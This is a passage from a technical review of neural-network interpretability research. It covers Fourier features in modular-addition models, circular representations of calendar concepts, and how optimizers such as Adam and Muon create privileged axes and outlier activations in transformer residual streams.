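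where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S_W. They attribute the LSTM's failure to the ratio of these eigenvalues, the condition number, which is so large that the periodic signal can disappear in the variation within groups. But the condition number depends on the axes too. In axes that make the within-group variance 1 in every direction, it is 1 and the bounds differ only by the factor T − 1. Fourier power is then a good guide to separability, because the new axes measure it relative to the variation that could hide it.

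The LSTM's criterion at period 10 was two orders of magnitude smaller than the transformer's, but this comparison needs some care because the formula requires S_W to have an inverse. It has none here without first projecting the embeddings onto at most 990 dimensions or taking a similar step. If all 1,000 embeddings are linearly independent, there is a direction along which every group has zero spread but the averages differ, so the ratio has no upper limit for either network. The held-out scores are therefore better evidence. Fu and colleagues raised the LSTM's held-out κ from chance to 85 for odd and even and to 39 for the last digit by adding residual connections.

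#### What the training text contributes

To find out where the readable structure comes from, they trained further transformers on altered text or with restricted attention.

| Training condition | κ for last digit |
|---|---|
| original text | 85.4 |
| at most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| at most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
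| no interaction between numbers | 45.0 |
| windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| sequences of numbers swapped with those of other texts | 28.8 |
| every number redrawn at random with its overall frequency | chance |

All ten conditions produced nearly the same spikes. The last condition preserves only how common each number is, so frequency alone is enough to produce spikes. Whether the last digit can be read depends on the words around a number, the other numbers nearby and the length of the context, which the other conditions remove separately.

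The choice of variable also matters. On the original text, κ was 85.4 for the last digit but only 63.5 for the remainder modulo 5. The last digit determines this remainder, so converting the digit probe's answers to remainders would give a κ of at least 83. The remainder probe does worse because a linear probe with five classes must treat 2 and 7, for example, as a single group, even if their embeddings are far apart.

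Results also differed among networks trained only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into blocks of three, the embedding spectrum had spikes at 2, 5 and 10, and κ was nearly perfect. Each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so the task requires remainders. With numbers below 1,000, each of which is a single token, the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and κ stayed near chance. One of these networks still learned to add pairs it had not seen, so a network can solve the task without making these particular remainders readable.

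### Do the earlier conclusions stand?

Fu and colleagues cite the modular-addition study among those that inferred from Fourier spectra that a model had learned modular structure, and they call this inference unreliable. The criticism is fair for the embedding's spectrum alone. But their alternative explanation, that frequent round numbers produce the spikes, doesn't fit the modular-addition data, where each number occurs about equally often, roughly 34 times in each position. The theorem doesn't usefully apply to that embedding either, because each remainder modulo 113 belongs to a single token, so there is no variation within groups.

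The test does apply to the neurons, where 113 pairs of inputs share each sum, and the published readings pass it. Along the worst of the ten reading directions, the cosine of the sum explains 93.2% of the variance. Differences between pairs with the same sum explain at most the other 6.8%, so the ratio of between-group to within-group variance is at least 13.7. Ablating these directions also made the network do worse than guessing. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a spectrum.

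The criticism applies more strongly to an earlier paper by four of the same authors, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.74% accuracy. Removing the high frequencies from the outputs of all attention and MLP layers reduced this to 27.08%. Part of that drop was inevitable, since logits with a sharp peak at one number contain high frequencies however the model computes them, and removing all periods shorter than about ten blurs the peak. Accuracy was 78.36% when the high frequencies were removed from attention alone and 98.10% when they were removed from the MLPs alone, a difference that is more informative than the overall drop.

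Zhou and colleagues also trained the smaller GPT-2 on addition from scratch, and it reached 53.95% accuracy. With frozen number embeddings from the pre-trained model, it reached 100% with all five random seeds. This shows that the embeddings contain something useful for addition, but Zhou and colleagues copied the whole embeddings, not only the periodic part.

Later probes provide some of the missing evidence. For GPT-2-XL, Fu and colleagues report κ values of 99.8, 98.4 and 99.4 for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. The 2024 study was therefore right that this model's embeddings encode these remainders, although the spikes alone were not enough to show it.

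## One direction or a plane: cosine, sine and the choice of phase

The claim we have been examining concerns cos(wx), but the modular-addition network also stores sin(wx). It could not add with cosines alone. At every frequency, the cosine has the same value for x and −x. Modulo 113, 110 is equivalent to −3, so the inputs 3 and 110 would get identical embeddings, even though adding 1 to each gives different answers. The sine changes sign between x and −x, so it distinguishes the two inputs. Once a layer holds both waves, the cosine's direction is one of many equivalent axes in a plane.

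### Every phase has a reading direction

Moving a wave along by a fixed angle φ, its phase, gives

cos(wx + φ) = cos φ·cos(wx) − sin φ·sin(wx)

Since φ is fixed, cos φ and sin φ are constants. If r reads the cosine and s reads the sine, then cos φ·r − sin φ·s reads the shifted wave.

Take p = 8, w = 2π/8 = π/4, x = 3 and φ = π/4. Then wx = 3π/4, so the cosine is −0.707 and the sine is 0.707. The shifted wave is cos π = −1, and the right-hand side gives the same value, 0.707·(−0.707) − 0.707·0.707 = −1. In the two-unit layer from the first section, with writing directions (2, 1) and (1, 1), the activation for x = 3 is (−0.707, 0). The reading directions were (1, −1) for the cosine and (−1, 2) for the sine, so the shifted wave's reading direction is 0.707·(2, −3) = (1.41, −2.12). Its dot product with the activation is −1.

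In this example φ equals w, so the shifted wave is cos(w(x + 1)). If we called the number 7 "zero", this wave would be the cosine. The modular-addition task allows such a renaming. If we rename every input x as x + c and every answer z as z + 2c, the task is still addition, and we can shift inputs and answers by different amounts because the network has separate weights for them. The cosine axis therefore depends on which input we call zero. Phases that don't correspond to any renaming also have reading directions.

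The plane does not depend on this choice. If u and v are the old writing directions, the new ones are cos φ·u − sin φ·v and sin φ·u + cos φ·v, which span the same plane but can have different lengths. In the example, the cosine's writing direction shrinks from 2.24 to 0.71 and the sine's grows from 1.41 to 2.55, while the sum of the squared lengths stays at 7. A report of how strongly a layer stores a frequency should give this sum, because the individual lengths depend on the choice of zero.

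In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with no attention and 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights followed a single wave, cos(wx + φ), with its own phase φ. Its weights to the possible answers z followed cos(wz + 2φ), with twice the phase. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle rather than clustered at zero.

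A neuron that squares its input, the simplified case in their theory, shows why. The square of cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ) contains the term cos(w(x + y) + 2φ). Multiplying this by the output weight gives

½·cos(w(x + y − z)) + ½·cos(w(x + y + z) + 4φ)

The addition algorithm needs the term on the left, which does not depend on φ. The term on the right varies with φ and averages to zero over neurons with evenly spread phases. The cancellation is incomplete because the same algebra leaves terms half as strong that favour the answers 2x and 2y. He and colleagues therefore call the output a "flawed indicator" of the correct answer. If all the neurons had phase zero, none of the unwanted terms would cancel, so the network works better with spread phases than it would with every neuron on the cosine axis.

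### Renaming the numbers by multiplication

A different renaming exchanges the frequencies. Write each number as x = 8t modulo 113 and use t as its new name. Addition survives, since 8t + 8t′ = 8(t + t′). But

cos(2π·14x/113) = cos(2π·112t/113) = cos(2πt/113)

so the key frequency 14 has become frequency 1, the slowest wave. This also explains why an answer off by 8 scored 0.998 at k = 14 in an earlier section: a step of 8 is the smallest possible step around that circle. In general, the renaming x = mt turns frequency k into km modulo p for any m not divisible by p. When p is prime, some m turns any given frequency into any other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* uses this to convert neurons of all frequencies to frequency 1. Neurons from an MLP and two kinds of transformer, all trained modulo 59, then look alike.

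If the initial weights and the choice of training pairs are random, they favour no set of names over another. Each frequency is then equally likely to become a key frequency, and the task can't explain why one copy of the network learned frequency 14 and another learned 40. Some sets of frequencies could still be easier to learn than others, because there are 3.8 million possible sets of five and renaming connects each set to at most 55 others.

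The random initialization determines which frequency dominates each neuron. He and colleagues prove for their simplified network that the frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the dominant one grows exponentially faster than the others because it combines a large initial size with an output phase that starts close to twice the input phase.

This explains which frequency a neuron adopts, but not which five of the 56 frequencies the transformer uses, because the 512 neurons in the modulo-23 network together cover all 11 frequencies. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves that a similar one-hidden-layer network must use every frequency to get the largest margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the runner-up's. Networks with trained embeddings use far fewer. According to a bound in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, the number of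 random frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, four are enough to give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer, which scores 4, beats every other answer by more than 0.4. Many different small sets therefore work, so the random initialization could determine which one the network uses.

### Why waves suit modular addition

Renaming x as x + c shifts every function of x by c steps. Complex waves respond to this in an especially simple way. Let χ(x) = cos(wx) + i·sin(wx), where i is the square root of −1. Then

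χ(x + c) = χ(c)·χ(x)

so a shift multiplies each wave by a fixed number and mixes none of them. In mathematical terms, the Fourier basis diagonalises the shifts, and it does so for all of them at once, as the textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out. No other basis does this. The shift by one step multiplies the p waves by p different numbers, which determines each wave up to a constant factor. Multiplying χ by the factor cos φ + i·sin φ turns its real part into cos(wx + φ), so the remaining freedom includes the choice of phase.

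Networks use real numbers, and for odd p the smallest space of non-constant real functions that every shift maps to itself is a plane. If a shift by one step multiplies a nonzero real function by λ, then λ to the power p must be 1, because p steps return the function to where it started. For odd p, the only real solution is λ = 1, which makes the function constant. A shift does more than rescale any other real function, but a cosine and sine of the same frequency span a plane that every shift maps to itself by rotating the pair. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) expresses this pairing in complex terms. With real weights, the coefficients of frequencies k and −k are complex conjugates, so together they are equivalent to one real number for the cosine and one for the sine.

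The mathematician Spencer Becker-Kahn argued in 2023 that this makes the learned algorithm natural. The network does not receive the number 3 as a magnitude but as its one-hot indicator, which is 1 at 3 and 0 elsewhere. Its task is to turn the indicators of x and y into the indicator of x + y, and that operation is a convolution:

Σₛ 1ₓ(t − s)·1ᵧ(s) = 1ₓ₊ᵧ(t)

In the convolution of the one-hot vectors for x and y, the only nonzero term has s = y and t − s = x, so t = x + y. A Fourier transform turns a convolution into one multiplication per frequency. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) also derives that the modular-addition target is diagonal in the Fourier basis. Becker-Kahn concluded that the network's use of waves is perhaps almost completely demystified, because waves are the one basis in which matrix multiplications can easily perform the operation.

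### Does the argument also cover ordinary addition?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that by the same argument a network trained on ordinary addition should also learn waves, because adding one-hot numbers without wrapping around is a convolution too. Shah guessed that it would instead turn each symbol back into a magnitude and add the magnitudes. He had heard that a language model stored the number of characters in a token as a magnitude, to judge whether a line of code was longer than 80 characters. He also cited a network that had learned magnitudes from ordinary addition, but conceded that its architecture more or less forced this result. Becker-Kahn replied that ordinary addition is the same as addition modulo a number larger than any sum that occurs. Shah answered that this was his point, because the network seems to learn something else when no examples wrap around.

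A short calculation supports Shah on the mathematics. A magnitude is a real function f with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). For ordinary addition, f(x) = x works, so one dimension is enough. Modulo p, adding 1 to itself p times gives 0, so p·f(1) = 0, and f must be zero everywhere. The convolution argument shows that waves can solve both ordinary and modular addition, but the wraparound in modular addition rules out the simpler solution of using a magnitude.

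His evidence has held up less well. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, places line breaks in fixed-width text. A linear probe on the residual stream after the first layers predicts the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985, so a reading direction for the magnitude exists. But when they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of the variance. Token lengths, the quantity in Shah's example, also lie on a strongly curved line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) repeated the analysis of character counts on another model and found a curve resembling a helix.

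Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension is not enough. First, spacing 150 counts far enough apart on a straight line to withstand noise would require very long vectors, and the normaliser before each component would squeeze the largest counts back together. Second, the model has to compare the count with the width of the line of text. In one dimension, the dot product is just the product of the two numbers, so it keeps rising with the count and has no threshold at the end of the line. In two or more dimensions, an attention head can rotate the curve for one quantity against the curve for the other so that their dot product is large only when the count is just below the width.

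The later evidence on addition itself is mixed, because the spectra of Fu and colleagues' single-token addition networks varied from run to run, a result neither side predicted.

### When a feature cannot be split into single directions

Many planes in activation space have natural axes. A layer might store latitude and longitude in a plane, and we would call these two features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) propose a criterion for when a feature with several dimensions can be split up like this. They call it reducible if some rotation, plus a constant, splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independence. Dog breeds with one axis each are an example of parts that are never active together, since a text that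 activates one breed's axis leaves the rest at zero. The cosine and sine of wx meet neither condition. They are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs but not independent, because a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0, and both are nonzero for most inputs.

Real activations rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information, in bits, between the two coordinates across 1,000 rotation angles. It is zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a straight line, and it is high if one part is often inactive. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

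| Points | Separability index | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| synthetic feature, reducible | 0.37 | 64% |
| synthetic feature, irreducible | 2.68 | 18% |
| days of the week in GPT-2 | 0.95 | 48% |

To find candidates, they used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They then grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. Three of the groups placed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score that combines the two indices.

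This is moderate support. The days lie between the two synthetic features on both measures, and the months drop to 105th place when the indices are combined in another way. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is purely statistical and that it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable features of this kind.

Continuity is further evidence for treating the days as one feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggests that if a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, it is more natural to speak of one multidimensional feature than of seven directions that occur together. Engels and colleagues found such placements in Mistral 7B, where "very early" on a day lies towards the day before and "very late" towards the day after. Anthropic also separates two meanings of "linear", since features on a circle can add together and grow in strength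 by scaling without being one-dimensional. Each point on the circle has its own direction with a fixed meaning, but none of these directions is privileged. When Engels and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with ten dictionary vectors on points from a single circle, the vectors spread out around it, and where they settled depended on the random seed.

The mixture index stays the same under any invertible change of basis, because it allows a band in any direction and measures the band's width relative to the spread of the points. The separability index can change, because its search covers only rotations. For example, if latitude and longitude fill a square evenly, some invertible matrices turn the square into a slanted parallelogram, and no rotation makes the parallelogram's two coordinates independent. This is not a problem in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, whose normalisers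 permit few changes of basis beyond rotations. In a stream without a normaliser, the search would have to cover all invertible matrices.

### Circles and ellipses

The same distinction decides whether a representation can meaningfully be called circular. Doubling one coordinate turns the points (cos(wx), sin(wx)) into (cos(wx), 2·sin(wx)), which lie on an ellipse. In the two-unit layer with writing directions (2, 1) and (1, 1), the activations lie on an ellipse almost seven times as long as it is wide, but the equally valid coordinates c and s from the first section put them on a circle. Roundness therefore depends on the inner product, but the order of the points around the loop doesn't. Nor does the number of dimensions, because an invertible matrix can't flatten a plane into a line.

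Whitening turns every ellipse that the cosine and sine can produce over all inputs into a circle, so roundness is uninformative. The substantive finding is that the seven days or twelve months lie near some ellipse in calendar order. This would be uninformative with only three values, because the corners of any triangle are evenly spaced around some ellipse.

The loops that represent days and months in Mistral 7B aren't flat. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found that both weave up and down through a third dimension, which a flat plot hides. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, and its representation as a manifold, a curve or surface that may bend through many dimensions. If the correspondence between values and points is continuous and one-to-one, a cycle must become a closed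 loop and a timeline an open curve, but either may be stretched and bent. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, position along the curve matched calendar order with a rank correlation above 0.99.

A dot product with a fixed direction can read out more functions of a variable when the activations for its values lie on a curve instead of a straight line. On a straight line, the dot product can give only the value itself, up to scale and a constant. If the curve also has coordinates for the value's square and cube, the dot product can give any cubic polynomial of the value.

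### Where the circles come from

No one trained GPT-2 or Mistral 7B specifically to add months, so the convolution argument doesn't explain their circles. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circles to statistics of the training text. Their theory concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Such a model approximately finds the main eigenvectors of a table of co-occurrence scores and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

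Suppose the names of the four seasons have a score of 3 with themselves, 1 with their neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. The table is

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| summer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Each row of the table is the row above shifted by one step, because the score depends only on the distance between two seasons. Waves diagonalise such a table, just as they diagonalise shifts. The table multiplies the cosine (1, 0, −1, 0) and the sine (0, 1, 0, −1) by 3, and the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1) by 1. The cosine and sine have the same eigenvalue, so they get writing vectors of the same length, which makes the circle round. The equal eigenvalues also leave the phase undetermined, because any other pair of axes in the plane would work equally well. Training fits the ordinary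 dot products of the embeddings to the table, so the roundness is not just a convention here.

Real text comes close to this pattern. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) examined the months in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The average score at each distance predicted the scores of individual pairs with an R² of 0.87. The embeddings formed two circles in separate planes. On one, neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart (the theory predicts 30). On the other, which goes around twice a year, they were typically 66 degrees apart (the theory predicts 60). The month of the year thus takes up at least four dimensions in these embeddings, and testing one plane at a time would miss part of it. Storan and colleagues also prove that the choice of base word, the month one calls zero, does not affect the result.

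They extend the theory to other symmetries, where the smallest unit can be larger than a plane. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the units have 3, 5, 7 and more dimensions. For stars and other celestial objects, they examined seven language models and report this pattern in five.

Historical years do not wrap around, but Karkada and colleagues derive waves for them too, and these waves don't fit a whole number of times into the range. The slow waves are the largest and give the curve its overall shape, while the faster ones add ripples. A weighted sum of the waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can still read off the year, with less error as it uses more waves. This resolves part of the disagreement about ordinary addition, because a linear probe can read a magnitude even if the model doesn't store it along a single direction.

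The circle of months doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months in the right order around a circle, apart from "May", which has other meanings. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and they carry enough information to reconstruct the circle. The proofs cover only word embeddings. Large language models show similar shapes, but they also use context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

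A circle in a language model can therefore come from the statistics of text, without any training on modular arithmetic, and finding one does not show how the model calculates. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B has a circle for the months but works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 in base 10 and then converting 14 to February.

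## Testing whether the individual coordinates are special

When rotating the axes of activation space doesn't change a network's function, that function gives no reason for one coordinate to differ from a randomly chosen direction. Yet Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in the residual streams of large language models reach values up to 20 times as large as those of any other coordinate. These outliers make quantization difficult, and they must be caused by something other than the function.

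A basis is privileged if the architecture or training makes its axes different from randomly rotated ones. This doesn't mean that each axis carries one interpretable variable. A coordinate with the same huge value on every input would stand out but carry no information about the input. In the modular-addition network, the neurons form a privileged basis and most of them respond to a single frequency, but the network still spreads each cosine over dozens of neurons. A privileged basis also doesn't have to match the axes of a separately trained network.

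### How axes become privileged

One reason individual coordinates can be special is that the activation function acts on each unit separately. As we saw with the quarter turn, no later matrix can undo a rotation applied before a ReLU. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether further training could compensate. They took an image network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, randomly rotated one layer's values before the nonlinearity, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Then they did the same to the next layer, and so on. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

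The residual stream has no such activation function, but the optimizer, which updates the weights during training, can also treat coordinates separately. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first average by the square root of the second. On the first training step, this leaves only the sign of each weight's gradient.

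Suppose a neuron writes to a stream with two coordinates, and the gradient of its two output weights is (3, 1). Leaving aside the minus sign and the learning rate, gradient descent takes the step (3, 1) and Adam takes the step (1, 1). If we rotate the stream's axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient has the coordinates (1.41, 2.83). Gradient descent takes the same step as before, written in the new coordinates. Adam takes the step (1, 1) again, but in the old coordinates this is (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction from its step before the rotation. The two versions of the network, which computed the same function before this step, generally compute different functions after it.

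An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if rotating the parameters rotates its whole path. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) gives a short proof that gradient descent has this property. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out that if two transformers differ only by a rotation of the residual stream, training them with such an optimizer on the same data in the same order means they produce the same outputs as each other throughout. Adam lacks this property because it is equivariant only to reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs.

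Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, showed the difference inside attention heads, where rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves the function unchanged. He trained pairs of transformers that started out identical except for such rotations, and compared them with pairs that started out differing by a random perturbation of about one part in ten million. With gradient descent, the rotated pairs drifted apart no more than the perturbed pairs. With Adam, the rotated pairs separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed pairs, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56% in relative terms.

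### The kurtosis test

Counting outliers requires a threshold for how large a value must be. In *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* (2023), Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Chris Olah of Anthropic avoided setting one by using kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are.

1. Take the activation vector a for one token, and treat its d coordinates as d samples from a single distribution.
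2. Subtract their mean m, and compute
   kurtosis = average of (aᵢ − m)⁴ / [average of (aᵢ − m)²]²
3. Average the result over many tokens and compare it with 3.

The value 3 comes from a standard way to draw a random direction: draw each coordinate independently from a standard normal distribution, then rescale the vector. This works because the joint distribution of the coordinates is the same in every direction. If each feature's writing direction is random in this sense, each coordinate of the activation is a weighted sum of normal variables, which is also normal. The fourth power of a standard normal variable averages 3 and its square averages 1, so the ratio is 3. Rescaling the vector does not change this ratio. With a finite number of coordinates d, the expected ratio is slightly lower. Without subtracting the mean, it is 3d/(d + 2), or 2.995 for 1,280 coordinates.

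A single outlier can raise the kurtosis sharply. If 1,279 coordinates are standard normal and one has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads that value over all the coordinates and brings the kurtosis back to about 3.

A layer can have a kurtosis of 3 even if its axes are special. Suppose each coordinate carries its own variable, and these variables are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The layer is then perfectly aligned with its axes, but its kurtosis is 3. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah acknowledge this possibility, though they expect many features to be sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, which would rule it out. Values well below 3 also point to special axes. If each coordinate carried a separate variable that is either 1 or −1, the kurtosis would be about 1, and a random rotation would raise it to about 3.

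### Ruling out the normaliser and rounding errors

Their main model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted any value with an absolute value above 6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded this threshold at least once, and the number grew in later layers. If features had random directions, each coordinate would receive only about 1/√1280, or 3%, of a large feature's size. The kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it almost exactly to 3.

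LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the heavy tails because it depends on the axes. The researchers trained a model whose normaliser did not subtract the mean and used a single learned scale for the whole vector. This model performed as well as the original, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose some of it when adding numbers of very different sizes, so a network might perform better if it keeps large features in coordinates of their own. If so, rotating the activations of a trained model should make it perform worse. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested this by multiplying all the weights that read from or write to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The test loss of about 3.02 rose by a tiny amount on average, much less than it varies between models trained from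 different random seeds.

Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients differ in size by many orders of magnitude. The researchers therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every component used the same rotation when writing to the residual stream and its inverse when reading. In the other, each read and each write had its own rotation.

| Model | Kurtosis in the axes of the stream | Kurtosis in the axes of the layers' inputs |
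|---|---|---|
| no rotation | far above 3 | far above 3 |
| one shared rotation | about 3 | about as high as without rotation |
| independent rotations | about 3 | slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

In exact arithmetic, the shared rotation has no effect on training. Each read undoes it, and the normaliser gives the same result with or without it, so the gradients are the same as in an ordinary model. Only rounding could make a difference. The outliers still appeared, and they were in the axes of the layers' weights rather than the axes in which the stream was stored, which is strong evidence against the rounding hypothesis.

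The independent rotations change training because the layers no longer share axes. The outliers almost disappeared under these rotations, so a single layer contributes little to them, and large outliers require many layers that favour the same axes. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, so the privileged basis is a side effect of training that the model doesn't need to perform well.

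Adam was the strongest remaining operation known to treat coordinates separately. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that Adam was responsible but noted that an unidentified mechanism could also be.

### Changing the optimizer

Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested this suspicion in 2024 by training the same language model with Adam and with gradient descent with momentum, which is rotation-equivariant. The model had 12 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They reported that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with gradient descent, which took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The choice of optimizer therefore determines whether outliers appear in that model, though Adam alone may not be enough to produce them.

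He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found that the normaliser matters too. They computed each coordinate's root mean square over many inputs, then took the kurtosis of these d numbers without subtracting their mean. The result is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and d if one dominates. A randomly oriented representation gives a value between 1 and about 3, depending on how many directions the activations fill, so only values above 3 point to outliers.

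The table shows the average over layers for language models with 125 million parameters, trained with the same learning rate. SOAP is an optimizer that computes rotated axes from the gradients and applies Adam in those axes. The model without normalisers has smaller updates to the residual stream and a separate mechanism to keep attention stable.

| Architecture | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| standard, with LayerNorm | 61.4 | 5.1 |
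| gated attention, with LayerNorm | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| without the standard normalisers | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Changing either the optimizer or the architecture reduces the outliers, and changing both nearly removes them. At 7 billion parameters, with AdamW, the model without normalisers had a peak kurtosis below 10, while the standard model exceeded 600 at the same loss. He, Noci and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from combining normalisers with coordinate-wise optimizers. This is compatible with the earlier Anthropic result, which ruled out only LayerNorm's dependence on the axes as a cause. He, Noci and colleagues likewise found outliers with every normaliser they tried, including one with no learned parameters.

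They also reduced the outliers while keeping AdamW, either by lowering the learning rate or by raising ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the denominator of each update. A larger ε makes the steps less dependent on each weight's own gradient history. In the 7-billion-parameter model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ brought the peak kurtosis below 10 but slowed training considerably.

The low values for SOAP are for the native coordinates. SOAP runs Adam in other axes, so those axes might be privileged instead, as in the model with the shared rotation. A measurement in the native coordinates would not detect this.

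#### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, is rotation-equivariant for the matrices it updates. It collects the gradients of a weight matrix in a running sum M, writes M as USVᵀ using the singular value decomposition, and takes the step UVᵀ, which replaces all nonzero singular values with 1. Rotating M to MQ turns the step into UVᵀQ, so the step rotates as well. Singh gives a general condition for optimizers that use only the current gradient matrix G. They respect every rotation Q of its columns exactly if the update has the form

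H(GGᵀ)·G

for some matrix-valued function H. A rotation turns GGᵀ into GQQᵀGᵀ, which is GGᵀ again, so H cannot depend on the choice of axes. Muon without its running sum passes this test, as does gradient descent. Any rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of G fails it.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the most striking result for Muon in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. After quantization to 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while a model trained with Adam averaged 26.5. But they also used a normaliser with a single scale and added a learned projection after the embedding, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of Muon. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found only small and mixed differences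 between Muon and Adam. On eight benchmarks, the activations of the Muon models had lower kurtosis on four, slightly higher on two and practically the same on the other two.

According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), developers typically train embeddings and biases with Adam, even in models described as trained with Muon. Embeddings write directly to the residual stream, so they could still make its axes special. This matters for current models because the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon.

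### Do different models have similar axes?

Kurtosis can show that some coordinates are unusually large, but not whether they respond to the same things in different models. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 12 language models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

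To compare two models, they recorded the residual streams of both on the same 627 sentences. Using one part of the sentences, they matched each coordinate of the target model to the source model coordinate most strongly correlated with it, positively or negatively. They then measured each pair's correlation on the held-out sentences and averaged over all pairs. Next, they rotated the source model's activations at random and repeated the matching. A rotation preserves all distances between activations, so the score can change only if the particular axes matter. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a coordinate doesn't score higher just because its values are large.

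With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average correlation was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different seeds had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as in the other pairs.

De Varda and colleagues used the same matching to compare the models with human brain data and with linguistic variables. The brain data came from people who read the same sentences in a scanner, and the targets were individual voxels (small volumes of tissue) in regions that process language. The linguistic variables were either labels marking examples as well-formed or ill-formed, or people's ratings of words.

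| Target | Native minus random correlation | Models with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| brain responses to 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| brain responses to 243 other sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| correct syntax | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| correct categories ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
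| sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

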